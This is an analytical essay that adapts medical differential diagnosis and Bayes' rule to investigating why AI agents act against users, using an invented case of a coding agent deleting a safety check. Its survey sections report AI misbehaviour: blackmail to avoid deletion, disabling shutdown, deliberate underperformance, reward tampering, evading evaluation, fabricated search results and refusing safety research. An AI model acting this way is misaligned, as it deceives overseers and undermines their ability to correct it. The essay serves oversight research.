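# Diagnosing AI misalignment as a clinical differential diagnosis with costly tests

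## AI failures, differential diagnosis and the cost of asking

AI misalignment, broadly defined, is behaviour by an AI system that goes against the wishes of the people it works for. A single misaligned action can have several causes, and observers often cannot tell which from the action alone. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits and runs software on its own. A developer tells it to get a build passing, which means the software must compile and pass its automatic tests. The agent gets the build to pass by removing a safety check that was making it fail, and the developer is unhappy with the result.

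Three explanations fit. The specification may have been incomplete, in which case the agent did what the developer asked, but the request left out the developer's wish to keep the check. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as taking the check for leftover code, and caused harm without realising that this went against anyone's wishes. Or it may have shown knowing disregard by removing the check even though it recognised that people would object.

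The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer instruction fixes an incomplete specification, but does little if the agent already knew what the developer wanted. Retraining makes sense if the agent made an honest mistake, but is mostly wasted if the instruction was badly worded. If the agent knowingly disregarded what the developer wanted, it may be prudent to take it out of service, though that would be an expensive overreaction to a badly worded request.

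People can help tell these apart. The developer can say what the instruction was supposed to allow, and an expert can read the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did. A human query is a question to a person whose answer is evidence about why the system failed. It takes time that the person could spend on other work, and the answer may be wrong. Doctors face a similar problem when several diseases fit the symptoms and the tests are imperfect, cost money and sometimes injure the patient. Medical researchers have developed many mathematical methods for this problem since the late 1950s.

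### Differential diagnosis and Bayes' rule

A differential diagnosis is a list of possible explanations for what a doctor has observed, each with a probability, which the doctor narrows by testing. Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of a reference manual for clinicians, gives the example of a patient with chest pain. Possible causes include acute coronary syndrome (a sudden drop in the heart's blood supply), a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung and a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). The doctor learns that the patient has a painful, swollen leg, a common source of clots, and that the heart tracing and chest X-ray are normal. These findings make embolism more probable and the other three less so. The next step is probably a CT scan of the lung's arteries, which shifts the probabilities again.

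An explanation's prior probability is its probability before a test result is known. Mandell prefers explicit numbers to phrases such as "highly likely" and "cannot exclude", which both doctors and patients misread, but he acknowledges that the numbers are only estimates.

A test's performance is measured by its sensitivity, which is how often the result is positive when the condition is present, and its specificity, which is how often the result is negative when the condition is absent. Measuring either one requires a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the true condition. If the test gives a reading on a scale, someone also has to choose the cutoff for a positive result, which trades sensitivity against specificity. A doctor who lowers the white blood cell count treated as a sign of appendicitis will catch more real cases but raise more false alarms. An expert who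 reads an agent's transcript for suspicious passages also has a cutoff, but probably couldn't state it.

The likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, which is how many times more probable a result is under one explanation than under another. For a positive result it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and for a negative result (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither explanation. In the companion chapter *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, Mandell treats a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it.

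Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of a condition are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Mandell's example is a dipstick test for urinary infection, with an assumed sensitivity of 71% and specificity of 85%. Of 1,000 women, 300 have an infection, so the prior probability is 0.3 and the prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.71/0.15, or 4.73. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 2.03, which is a probability of 67%. Counting the women gives the same answer, because 213 infected women and 105 healthy ones test positive, and 213 out of 318 is 67%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.34 and lowers the probability to 13%.

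A positive result from the same dipstick is less likely to indicate infection where infection is rare. If only 5% of the women have an infection, a positive result raises the probability to just 20%, so most positives are false. Among AI failures, this matters most for knowing disregard, if it is as rare as people hope, because a reviewer who is usually right could still raise more false alarms than true ones.

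When there are more than two explanations, the rule applies to each pair. The odds of one explanation against another after an answer are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the answer's probability under the first explanation to its probability under the second. An answer can therefore be very informative about one pair and useless for another.

### Where the approach comes from

Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959) applied symbolic logic, probability and value theory to how physicians reason. Few clinicians of the time knew any of these subjects. Fieschi and Gouvernet's 1999 commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, divides the method into three steps: finding the possible diagnoses, ordering them by probability, and choosing the most useful action.

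The doctor first uses logic alone to work out which combinations of diseases are consistent with the patient's symptoms and with medical knowledge about which symptoms go with which diseases. The doctor then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is. Ledley and Lusted treated the probability of a symptom given a disease as textbook knowledge that is stable and valid for every doctor. The prior probability of the disease depends on the place, the season and the kind of patient a practice attracts, so each doctor has to estimate it locally and keep it up to date. Finally, the doctor picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For a doctor who can't supply probabilities, Ledley and Lusted suggested maximin, a cautious rule from game theory that makes the worst outcome as good as possible,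 if necessary by randomising between actions.

The division between stable and local knowledge may not fully hold for AI. A disease looks much the same from one decade to the next, but developers replace their models far more often, and a reviewer's error rate on one model's transcripts might not hold for its successor. Both kinds of knowledge may need regular re-estimation.

The 1959 method treats all the observations as available at once and leaves out how the doctor should gather them. Fieschi and Gouvernet consider this its most important limit, and trace it partly to the computers of the day, which processed jobs in batches and could not interact with a physician step by step.

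Attempts to fill that gap introduced test costs. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of further testing and the value of the evidence it might provide. The program had a store of medical knowledge, a component that used it to interpret signs and symptoms, and another that kept re-evaluating which test to do next. A related report, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, describes a program that selects tests by both their cost and the seriousness of the misdiagnoses they might prevent. These methods cover most of what an investigator of AI failures would want, with people's time replacing laboratory fees in the calculation.

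Decision analysis, the general name for this style of reasoning, was then proposed for clinical use. Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973), in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, complained that medical schools taught facts but made little formal effort to teach the logic of using them, and offered decision analysis as a remedy. Clinicians were lukewarm. According to Elstein (2004), in *On the origins and development of evidence-based medicine and medical decision making*, decision analysis came to be used in writing guidelines, in cost-effectiveness studies and in health policy, while doctors took more readily to evidence-based medicine, which also uses Bayesian principles but relies less on formal models. Fieschi and Gouvernet add that ordinary physicians had trouble interpreting advice given as probabilities. Engineers may be similarly reluctant to run these calculations after every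 AI incident. It may be more realistic for specialists to do the calculations once and write the result into a guideline, as they do in medicine.

### Clinical frameworks for AI faults

Two recent proposals borrow more openly from medicine, but from different parts of it. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers in Tokyo and New Delhi, objects that people use words such as "hallucination" for quite different failures. It defines a disease as a classifiable anomaly in an AI system, and diagnosis as assigning anomalous outputs to a disease category. The accompanying manual, DSA-1, is modelled on psychiatry's diagnostic handbook. It lists 45 disorders in nine chapters and gives criteria, suggested treatments and an expected course for each disorder. The researchers drew the categories from incident databases, academic papers and press reports, using several rounds of drafting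 by language models and editing by hand.

The classification covers all kinds of anomalies, from faults in memory to faults in ethics, and why an agent acted against a user's wishes is only a small part of it. The chapter on input and perception includes a disorder called over-literal interpretation. This resembles incomplete specification, but it places the fault in the system, while an investigator might place it in the request. The choice affects the treatment, because retraining the system does not correct a developer's instruction.

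The framework is at an early stage as a guide to testing. It links sensitivity and specificity to "detectability", a notion from risk assessment, but does not measure either for any of the 45 disorders or assign a cost to any examination. The researchers leave to future work the test of whether two assessors would reach the same diagnosis. They also acknowledge that they had no expert consensus and have not yet systematically worked out which competing conditions a diagnostician should consider for each disorder, and without those lists there is not yet a differential diagnosis in the usual sense.

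*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) is more ambitious and proposes a whole discipline with fifteen branches. It separates a model's core (its trained weights) from its shell (everything around the core, including instructions, memory, tools and hardware). It gives diagnostic criteria for five syndromes, including exclusion criteria, and lists other syndromes that could produce similar findings. In Deceptive Alignment Syndrome, a model behaves well under evaluation and pursues other objectives in deployment. This syndrome is the closest of the five to knowing disregard, but it describes a lasting disposition rather than the reason for a single act.

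The passage in Jeong closest to the coding-agent problem concerns harmful output. A badly written system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) can produce the same harmful output as a defect in the weights. The first calls for rewriting the prompt and the second for changing the model, but Jeong holds that current tools cannot tell them apart. The examination that would do so is the third of five planned diagnostic layers, and the last three exist only as concepts. The first layer has a working tool, Neural MRI, which looks inside small models to see which components matter for a given output. Jeong reports that its scans indicated where further training would leave a model fragile, but this finding concerns robustness and provides no error rate for diagnosing why an agent removed a safety check. Jeong also does not estimate the resources each examination would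 take, and the criteria for the five syndromes have been used in only one case report.

Jeong first classified Mistral 7B's extreme sensitivity to its assigned persona as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis because the evidence came only from a stress test. Under the rule Jeong adopted afterwards, a controlled experiment shows what a model can do, but confirming a disorder requires evidence of impairment and harm in unrestricted use.

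Both proposals supply names, categories and forms for case reports, but neither covers the problem Gorry and Barnett worked on in medicine, which was how to choose a test by its accuracy and cost. Bayes' rule applies to any subject, so it doesn't need to be tested again on AI systems, but the tests' error rates and costs do need to be measured there.

### The coding agent in numbers

All the numbers that follow are invented to show how the method works. They are not estimates of how often real agents fail for any of these reasons.

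After the agent removes the safety check, the company can take one of three actions: rewrite the instruction, add a guard that blocks such edits and retrain the agent, or suspend the agent. The table gives the prior probability of each cause and the loss from each action if that cause is true.

| | Incomplete specification | Honest mistake | Knowing disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
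| Loss if the company rewrites the instruction | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Loss if it adds a guard and retrains | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| Loss if it suspends the agent | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary. Every column contains a zero because each loss is measured relative to the best action for that cause. The large figures represent the harm an agent might do if it knowingly disregards people's wishes and stays in service with a better instruction or one more guard. The 40s represent the work lost by suspending an agent that needed only a smaller correction. A manager who refused to give any probabilities and chose the action with the smallest worst-case loss would always suspend the agent, since the loss from suspension is never more than 40.

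The table simplifies by assuming that exactly one cause is true. The same assumption causes trouble in medicine, where Mandell warns that a breathless patient with a known lung disease may also have a clot. Similarly, an instruction can be vague even when the agent knows what the developer would have wanted.

Before acting, the company can ask either of two questions. For Question A, it asks the developer who gave the instruction whether removing the check was an acceptable way to carry it out. This costs 1, in the same units as the losses. For Question B, an expert reviews the transcript for signs that the agent foresaw the objection, then either flags the transcript or does not. This costs 3.

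| Probability of the answer if the cause is | Incomplete specification | Honest mistake | Knowing disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A: the requester says "yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Question B: the expert flags the transcript | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Question A tests for incomplete specification with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. A "yes" is four times as probable under that cause as under either of the others. It doesn't help distinguish an honest mistake from knowing disregard, because the requester is equally likely to say "yes" under both. Question B tests for knowing disregard with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. A flag is eight times as probable under knowing disregard as under either alternative, and it doesn't change the odds between an incomplete specification and an honest mistake. Both ratios are below 10, the threshold Mandell gives for strong evidence.

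Question A has a low cost and concerns the most probable cause. Question B has three times the cost and concerns a cause with only a one in ten chance, but choosing the wrong remedy when that cause is present results in a loss of 150 or 200. Choosing between the questions requires calculating each one's value of information, the amount by which its answer is expected to reduce the loss from the decision that follows.

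## Listing the possible explanations of a failure

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the explanations on the list. An explanation left off has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so no answer from a developer or an expert can raise it. The coding-agent example started with three explanations already listed, but an investigator facing a real failure has to compile the list by considering how both requests and systems can go wrong.

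### Requests that leave something out

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, trace faulty requests to the user's expectations. People choose an instruction by imagining what the system will do with it, and the instruction fails when the system does something else. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor. The user wanted good leaves, but forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use bad ones.

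They call a stated goal misaligned with the person's true goal if the robot has at least one plan that achieves the stated goal without achieving the true one. Whether a goal is misaligned therefore depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on the wording. For example, "make tea" may be a good instruction until someone leaves an old packet of tea in the cupboard. The robot could then use the old leaves, so the request is misaligned even if the robot happens to pick the good ones.

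Mechergui and Sreedharan draw on research in human-aware AI, which identifies three differences between people and systems that lead to such surprises. The two may know different things about the task, differ in how well they reason from what they know, or describe the task in different terms. The user in the tea example also gives the robot a plan to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, so the difference here is one of knowledge. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses such plans to choose questions for the user.

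Any of these differences could explain the missing safety check. The developer may not have known that the check was what stopped the build, or that the agent had permission to delete it. The developer may also have known both facts but never put them together, while the agent quickly found that deleting the check was the shortest route to a passing build. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) points out that a person and a system with identical information can reach different decisions because people have a limited capacity for working out consequences. Most research had dealt only with differences in knowledge. Differences in vocabulary, the terms in which a person represents and reasons about a task (*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, 2024), are easier to overlook. A developer might call a build "passing" when it is fit to release, while the agent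 uses the word to mean that the test program reports no errors. Mechergui and Sreedharan's mathematics leaves out this difference because it assumes that the user and robot describe the world with the same set of facts.

The specification is incomplete when the person failed to foresee something. The same differences can also lead the agent to make an honest mistake, if it doesn't know why the check exists or can't work out what will follow from removing it.

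### Faults in the system

The simplest cause on the system's side is lack of capability. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from bad priorities, using 150 simulated scenarios in which an agent's task or survival conflicts with people's interests. One score records whether people came out well at the end. For the other, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether it put people first throughout. In the text-only scenarios, GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, reached a good outcome in 35% of runs but put people first in 47%, so at least 12% of its runs look like well-meant failures. For GPT-5 the gap was about 5 points. The judge relies heavily on what the agents wrote, so an agent that kept its motives out of its written reasoning could score well.

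Training can also leave a system with the wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data favours something the designers did not want, and the system learns to exploit the flaw. For example, a coding agent whose training rewarded any passing build might learn to delete whatever stops the build from passing. In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal is compatible with several goals, and the system learns one that works in training but leads to bad results in new situations. An agent that had only seen obsolete checks cause failures might learn to treat every failing check as obsolete, including one that matters. "Specification" here means the reward and data that developers use to train a system, not the instruction that a user gives it later.

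The two faults can combine. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained in settings that rewarded flattery occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

A flawed reward explains why an agent habitually deletes checks, but not whether it recognises, on a given occasion, that people would object. "Flawed reward" and "knowing disregard" can therefore both apply to the same failure, and evidence for one need not count against the other.

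### Misalignment and mistake

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something alarming, and its conclusion depends on what the model knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article by researchers in this new field, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The researchers take the distinction from Shah and colleagues, who define it by the developer's intent rather than the user's. Both definitions of misalignment are narrower than the broad sense of the term.

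Much then depends on what counts as knowing, which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system "knows" a reason for its output if it could in principle predict that reason, even if it can't put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason. Shah and colleagues call such a reason intrinsic. In their example of an extrinsic reason, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. The joke is a mistake because the harm comes from a fact outside the system.

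By this standard, a loan-approval system that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, whether or not it knows that people would object. So is a trading system whose training has led it to sincerely believe that its insider trading is legitimate. This wide definition suits a developer, who has to fix a fault inside the model in either case. But it is too wide to define knowing disregard, because an expert could search the trading system's entire transcript for signs that it foresaw an objection and find none.

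Their category of mistakes is also broad. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so an agent that misread the code falls in the same category as one that nobody told about the check. A company would want to separate these, because a better instruction helps only the agent that lacked information.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

*Model Incrimination*, a research paper on model forensics, starts from the premise that a concerning action alone does not establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same action. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates this with two AI gardeners, Alpha and Beta, whose owners both want native plants in a natural style. Training has distorted Alpha's idea of beauty, so it plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta understands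 what its owner wants but has acquired the goal of running efficiently, and a plain field of grass is the best way to achieve that. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass afterwards.

The formal version has four variables. H is the goal the human intends, A is the agent's actual goal, B is its behaviour, and O is 1 when someone is evaluating the agent and 0 otherwise. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Alpha's condition, which Young calls goal drift, satisfies

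I(H;A) ≪ the total uncertainty about H, and I(A;B | O=1) ≈ I(A;B | O=0).

In words, the human's goal is a poor guide to the agent's, but the agent's behaviour follows from its own goal equally well whether or not anyone is watching. Beta's condition, deceptive alignment, satisfies

I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0),

so its behaviour is a poor guide to its goal under observation and a better one otherwise.

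Young's central claim is that the two failures can produce nearly the same distribution of observed behaviour. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so watching the agent barely changes an investigator's odds. The gardens don't illustrate this very well, because an owner who visits would see tulips in one and native flowers in the other. The claim fits better when the owner sees only the damage afterwards, like a developer who finds that a check is missing.

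The formulas are hard to use in an actual investigation. Young acknowledges that nobody can directly measure a language model's goal, and proposes a first test with a simple agent collecting items on a grid, but reports no results. Mutual information is also calculated over a range of cases. If an owner's wish never varies, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so I(H;A) is zero however faithfully the gardener serves it. An investigator with one deleted check therefore can't use the formulas until someone runs the agent on many tasks with different goals.

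Another difficulty is that the formulas separate agents by whether they behave differently when observed, and knowing disregard doesn't require that. An agent that openly deletes a check, knowing that the developer will be angry, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so the formulas would classify it as a case of goal drift.

Young's work suggests a practical test, which is to vary whether the agent appears to be observed and compare its behaviour. A change would count against simple confusion. If nothing changed, both an honest mistake and open disregard would remain possible.

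### Three rules for the list

Three rules from medicine may help turn these causes into a usable list. Their support comes partly from arithmetic and partly from evidence about doctors, not from experiments with people who investigate AI failures.

The first rule is to group explanations that share a remedy. The expected loss from an action is the sum of its losses under each explanation, weighted by that explanation's probability. If two explanations give the same loss for every available action, only their combined probability affects the result, so telling them apart cannot improve the decision. For example, a gap in the developer's knowledge and a misunderstanding over the word "passing" both call for a rewritten instruction, so both can be listed under incomplete specification. Shah and colleagues define their broad areas of risk in the same way, grouping harms that need similar countermeasures.

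The right way to group explanations depends on who is deciding what to do. A company that rents its coding agent might respond to a flawed reward and a badly generalised goal in the same way, by adding a guard and complaining to the supplier. The supplier needs to distinguish between them because it would fix a flawed reward by improving the reward, but a badly generalised goal by making the training more varied.

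Grouping also makes the answers slightly harder to interpret. Suppose the requester would say "yes" with probability 0.9 if the problem was a gap in knowledge and 0.6 if it was vocabulary. If the two are equally likely, the probability of a "yes" for the group is 0.75. After one "yes", the knowledge gap makes up 60% of the group's probability, and the chance of a "yes" to another question of the same kind rises to 0.78. The change is small here but would be larger if the grouped explanations were less alike.

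A second rule is to keep rare explanations on the list if missing them would be disastrous. Doctors keep a tear in the aorta on the list for chest pain, although most patients have something else. In the coding-agent example, the chance of knowing disregard is only one in ten, but this explanation contributes 15 of the expected loss of 20 from adding a guard. If it were left off the list, the guard would look far safer than it is, and nobody would pay an expert to read the transcript.

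The same arithmetic limits how many imagined disasters an investigator needs to check. An explanation with a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 150 contributes 0.15 to the expected loss. That is less than the loss from asking any question, so checking for that explanation alone cannot be worthwhile. Investigators should be somewhat slower to rule out knowing disregard this way, though. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a competent misaligned model will tend to act where it has plausible deniability. If so, an innocent explanation that fits the facts is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks.

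The third rule is to reserve some probability for "none of these". In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and asked how probable various diagnoses and outcomes were. The physicians tended to discount possibilities that the question did not name. People generally judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen, so they may give the named explanations probability that belongs to the unnamed ones. For the missing check, the unnamed explanations might include a colleague who edited the same file, a faulty tool, or hostile text in the code that hijacked the agent.

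The reserve can also help the investigator notice when none of the listed explanations fits well. Suppose the investigator gives "none of these" a prior of 0.1 and scales the three original priors down proportionally to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09. Nobody knows how likely each answer would be under an unnamed cause, so the investigator sets each of those probabilities to 0.5. The requester then says that removing the check was acceptable, and the expert flags the transcript. If the two answers are independent given the cause, the probability of "none of these" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, because that pair of answers is unlikely under every named explanation. Without that entry, all the probability would have gone to three explanations that fit badly.

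### Several causes at once

Real failures can have more than one cause, though the coding-agent table assumed only one. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything, and they expect many incidents to be mixtures. If a vague instruction gave an agent an opportunity for knowing disregard, a "yes" from the requester confirms that the instruction was vague but is little evidence about the disregard.

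One solution is to list combinations of causes as separate explanations, as Ledley and Lusted did with diseases. Three causes give seven combinations and ten give 1,023, so the list quickly becomes too long. Adding a combination only when it needs its own remedy is more practical. A vague instruction together with knowing disregard qualifies, since the company would have to rewrite the instruction and suspend the agent. A vague instruction together with a small misreading of the code probably doesn't need its own remedy.

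### How common each cause is

Priors should come from records of similar failures, but these records are still limited for AI. One source is the alarming behaviours that researchers have already investigated. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten of these and reports benign explanations for them.

| Alarming behaviour | Explanation reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers inserted fake defamatory content about its developer, Anthropic | It took the content for an attack by planted text, which training had taught it to ignore |
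| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation | They may have taken the request for an attempt to trick them past their safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview finished tasks by aggressive methods that users would not endorse | An excessive drive to complete the user's goal outweighed the risk |
| Models blackmailed people who were about to delete them | The prompt told them to consider their ability to keep pursuing their goals; removing this cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% |
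| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in behavioural tests | It often saw the test as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences |
| Models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, despite instructions not to | They were confused about which instruction came first; a clarification ended the behaviour |
| Gemini models took the very action that a test was designed to catch | They recognised the test and deliberately played along |
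| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was corrupted; instructions for that situation ended the behaviour |
| Kimi K2 Thinking copied test answers into a prompt that it was supposed to improve | Poor judgement; it stopped when it had to note the risk after every turn |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test | It often read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform |

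Some of these cases fit the label "benign" better than others. The shutdown case looks like an incomplete specification, and the Kimi case looks like an honest mistake. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to place, because an agent so eager to finish the task that it overrides a known risk is close to knowing disregard. The Gemini models that played along evidently recognised what the test was for. If a behaviour stops after a clarification, that doesn't prove the agent was ignorant of what people wanted, because a clearer instruction might also restrain an agent that had known and had exploited the gap in the original instruction.

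The ten cases also can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign, even though all ten had benign explanations. The article's stated purpose in listing them was to show that concerning behaviour often has benign reasons, so a case with a sinister explanation would not have fit. Many of the behaviours also come from artificial tests. For a related set of investigations, *Why did my model do that*, the researchers chose unprompted behaviours with several plausible motives, which are good for practice but are not a random sample either. The cases are more useful as a source of candidates for the list, including explanations few people would have thought of in advance, such as a model inventing search results because it believed it was under attack.

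The best evidence on how often different causes occur comes from a study of ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software projects. They found 16,118 episodes, supported by the logs, in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and they used a language model to classify the causes. The right-hand column gives the closest match among the three explanations.

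| Cause | Share of episodes | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | Honest mistake or knowing disregard |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.9% | Any |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% | Incomplete specification |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.1% | Honest mistake |
| Going beyond the request | 9.5% | Honest mistake or knowing disregard |
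| Losing track of earlier context | 4.3% | Honest mistake |
| Default habits overriding a stated preference | 2.4% | Honest mistake or knowing disregard |

The shares add up to 106% because an episode could have several causes. At most 6% of episodes therefore have more than one label, but this probably understates the real overlap because the researchers told annotators to focus on the most central causes.

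The right prior for incomplete specification depends on what else the investigator knows, so it should not always be about 15%. When an agent had violated an explicit constraint, Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of cases to failure to follow a clear instruction. When an agent had misread what the developer wanted, an underspecified instruction was a cause in 44% of cases. The developer in the coding-agent example never told the agent to keep the check, so 44% is the better starting point and the invented prior of 0.5 is reasonable. The setting also matters, since underspecified instructions accounted for 18% of episodes in code editors and 11% at the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs.

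The table is much less useful for diagnosing knowing disregard, which has no category of its own. The large class of failures to follow a clear instruction could include many such cases or almost none. Concealed disregard would rarely appear in the table, because developers had no reason to push back on something they hadn't noticed. Causes were also the hardest labels to agree on. Two human annotators gave identical labels in 65% of a sample, and the model matched their reconciled labels in 72%. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell while violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share, so an investigator should prefer recent records to old ones.

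In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as open disobedience. A first screening left 183,420 posts. A language model then scored each post out of nine, and a score of five or more meant that scheming or something related to it was a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. This left 698 distinct incidents. About three-quarters of them (516) scored exactly five, the lowest qualifying score, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the report's credibility in some doubt.

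The researchers instructed the model to assume a mundane error whenever it was in doubt. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it builds a sceptical prior into the count, so multiplying the result by another sceptical prior would apply the same doubt twice. Two human reviewers scored how bad 52 posts looked and agreed fairly well, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But no one had established the true cause of each incident, so there was no reference standard for measuring the reviewers' accuracy.

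Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, which can't serve as the prior for scheming because the number of failures from which the 698 came is unknown. The posts are ones that people found striking enough to share, and most AI failures never reach X.

A company could get a better figure by investigating a random sample of its own failures, including dull ones. If it examined 60 and found no knowing disregard, it could be 95% confident that the true share of failures involving it was below about 5%, provided its investigators would have recognised every case.

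## What people's answers can show, and how reliable they are

A company can learn its own priors only if its investigators can recognise each cause when it occurs, which depends on the questions they ask. The error rates for questions A and B in the coding-agent example were invented. Real error rates depend on who answers, what that person could know, and how the investigator words the question.

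### What each kind of question can separate

The table sorts human queries into four kinds, with the missing safety check as the example.

| Kind of question | Example | What it helps to separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted outcome | "Was removing the check an acceptable way to get the build passing?" | Incomplete specification from the other two causes | Honest mistake or knowing disregard |
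| Belief about the system | "What did you expect the agent to change?" | One source of a faulty request from another | What the agent knew |
| Comparison of two behaviours | "Which of these two patches do you prefer?" | One missing wish from another | Why the agent acted against the wish |
| Expert judgement of a transcript | "Did the agent foresee the objection?" | Knowing disregard from the other two causes | Incomplete specification or honest mistake |

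Like Question A, any question about what outcome someone wanted can't distinguish an honest mistake from knowing disregard. A developer who wanted to keep the check will object just as strongly whether the agent misread the code or knowingly disregarded what the developer wanted. Asking again, or asking a colleague who shares the developer's goals, doesn't help to tell the two apart.

Questions about beliefs are more useful when the investigator can compare the answers with the logs. Suppose the developer thought the agent could read the design notes, which explain why the check exists, but the logs show that it had no access to them. The developer's false belief explains why the instruction was so short. The agent's lack of information also makes an honest mistake more likely relative to knowing disregard, although that evidence comes from the logs, and the developer's answer only helped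 the investigator find it.

The investigator can measure how much a wish matters to the developer by offering a choice. For example, one patch might keep the check and take an extra day, while another removes the check. The developer's choice helps with writing a better instruction, but it doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. To learn that, the investigator needs the expert, who depends on what the agent wrote down.

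Some systems allow a finer diagnosis. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) considers a health app that recommends a run to a user who doesn't want to run in the rain. The app may have missed the rain, ranked the options wrongly, or lacked any rule about rain. In the proposed dialogue, the app states the goal, action and context behind its advice, and the user picks out the part that is wrong. The app then traces that part to a stored fact, a preference or a missing rule, and the user corrects it. This depends on the app reasoning with explicit logical rules that it can display, which a language model doesn't have. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tried the dialogue with users.

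### Asking about expectations

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) models mathematically how a person's false beliefs lead to a faulty objective, and derives questions from the model. It describes the task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A transition function gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Dᴿ is the robot's true version of the task, without the reward, and Dᴴ is the person's version, which may be wrong about what the actions do.

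An expectation is a condition on how often the robot visits certain states. The expected frequency is 0 for a state the person wants the robot to avoid and above 0 for a state they want it to reach. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all their expectations in Dᴴ. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in Dᴿ fails to meet at least one expectation. A person can therefore reason correctly from their beliefs and still misspecify the reward.

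In one example, a robot can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads there. Any reward function that the supervisor would accept makes the robot press the switch that the supervisor believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. No single reward function works both in the real task and in the task as the supervisor understands it, so a method that searches for the person's one "true" reward cannot succeed here.

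The example depends on rewards being attached to actions. The robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward the pressing of a switch. A supervisor who confused the switches would still get the right result if they could reward arrival in the safe state. An investigator therefore has good reason to ask about outcomes before methods, because a person's answer about outcomes can be right even if they are wrong about how the system works. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly conclude that the robot should try to meet the expectations themselves, since these carry over from one version of the task to the other.

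The robot doesn't know the expectations, so their algorithm works backwards from the reward. It makes two lists, both calculated in Dᴴ:

- Candidate forbidden states are those that no optimal policy visits. If the person had thought the reward would lead to a forbidden state, they would have chosen a different reward.
- Candidate goal states are those that every optimal policy visits.

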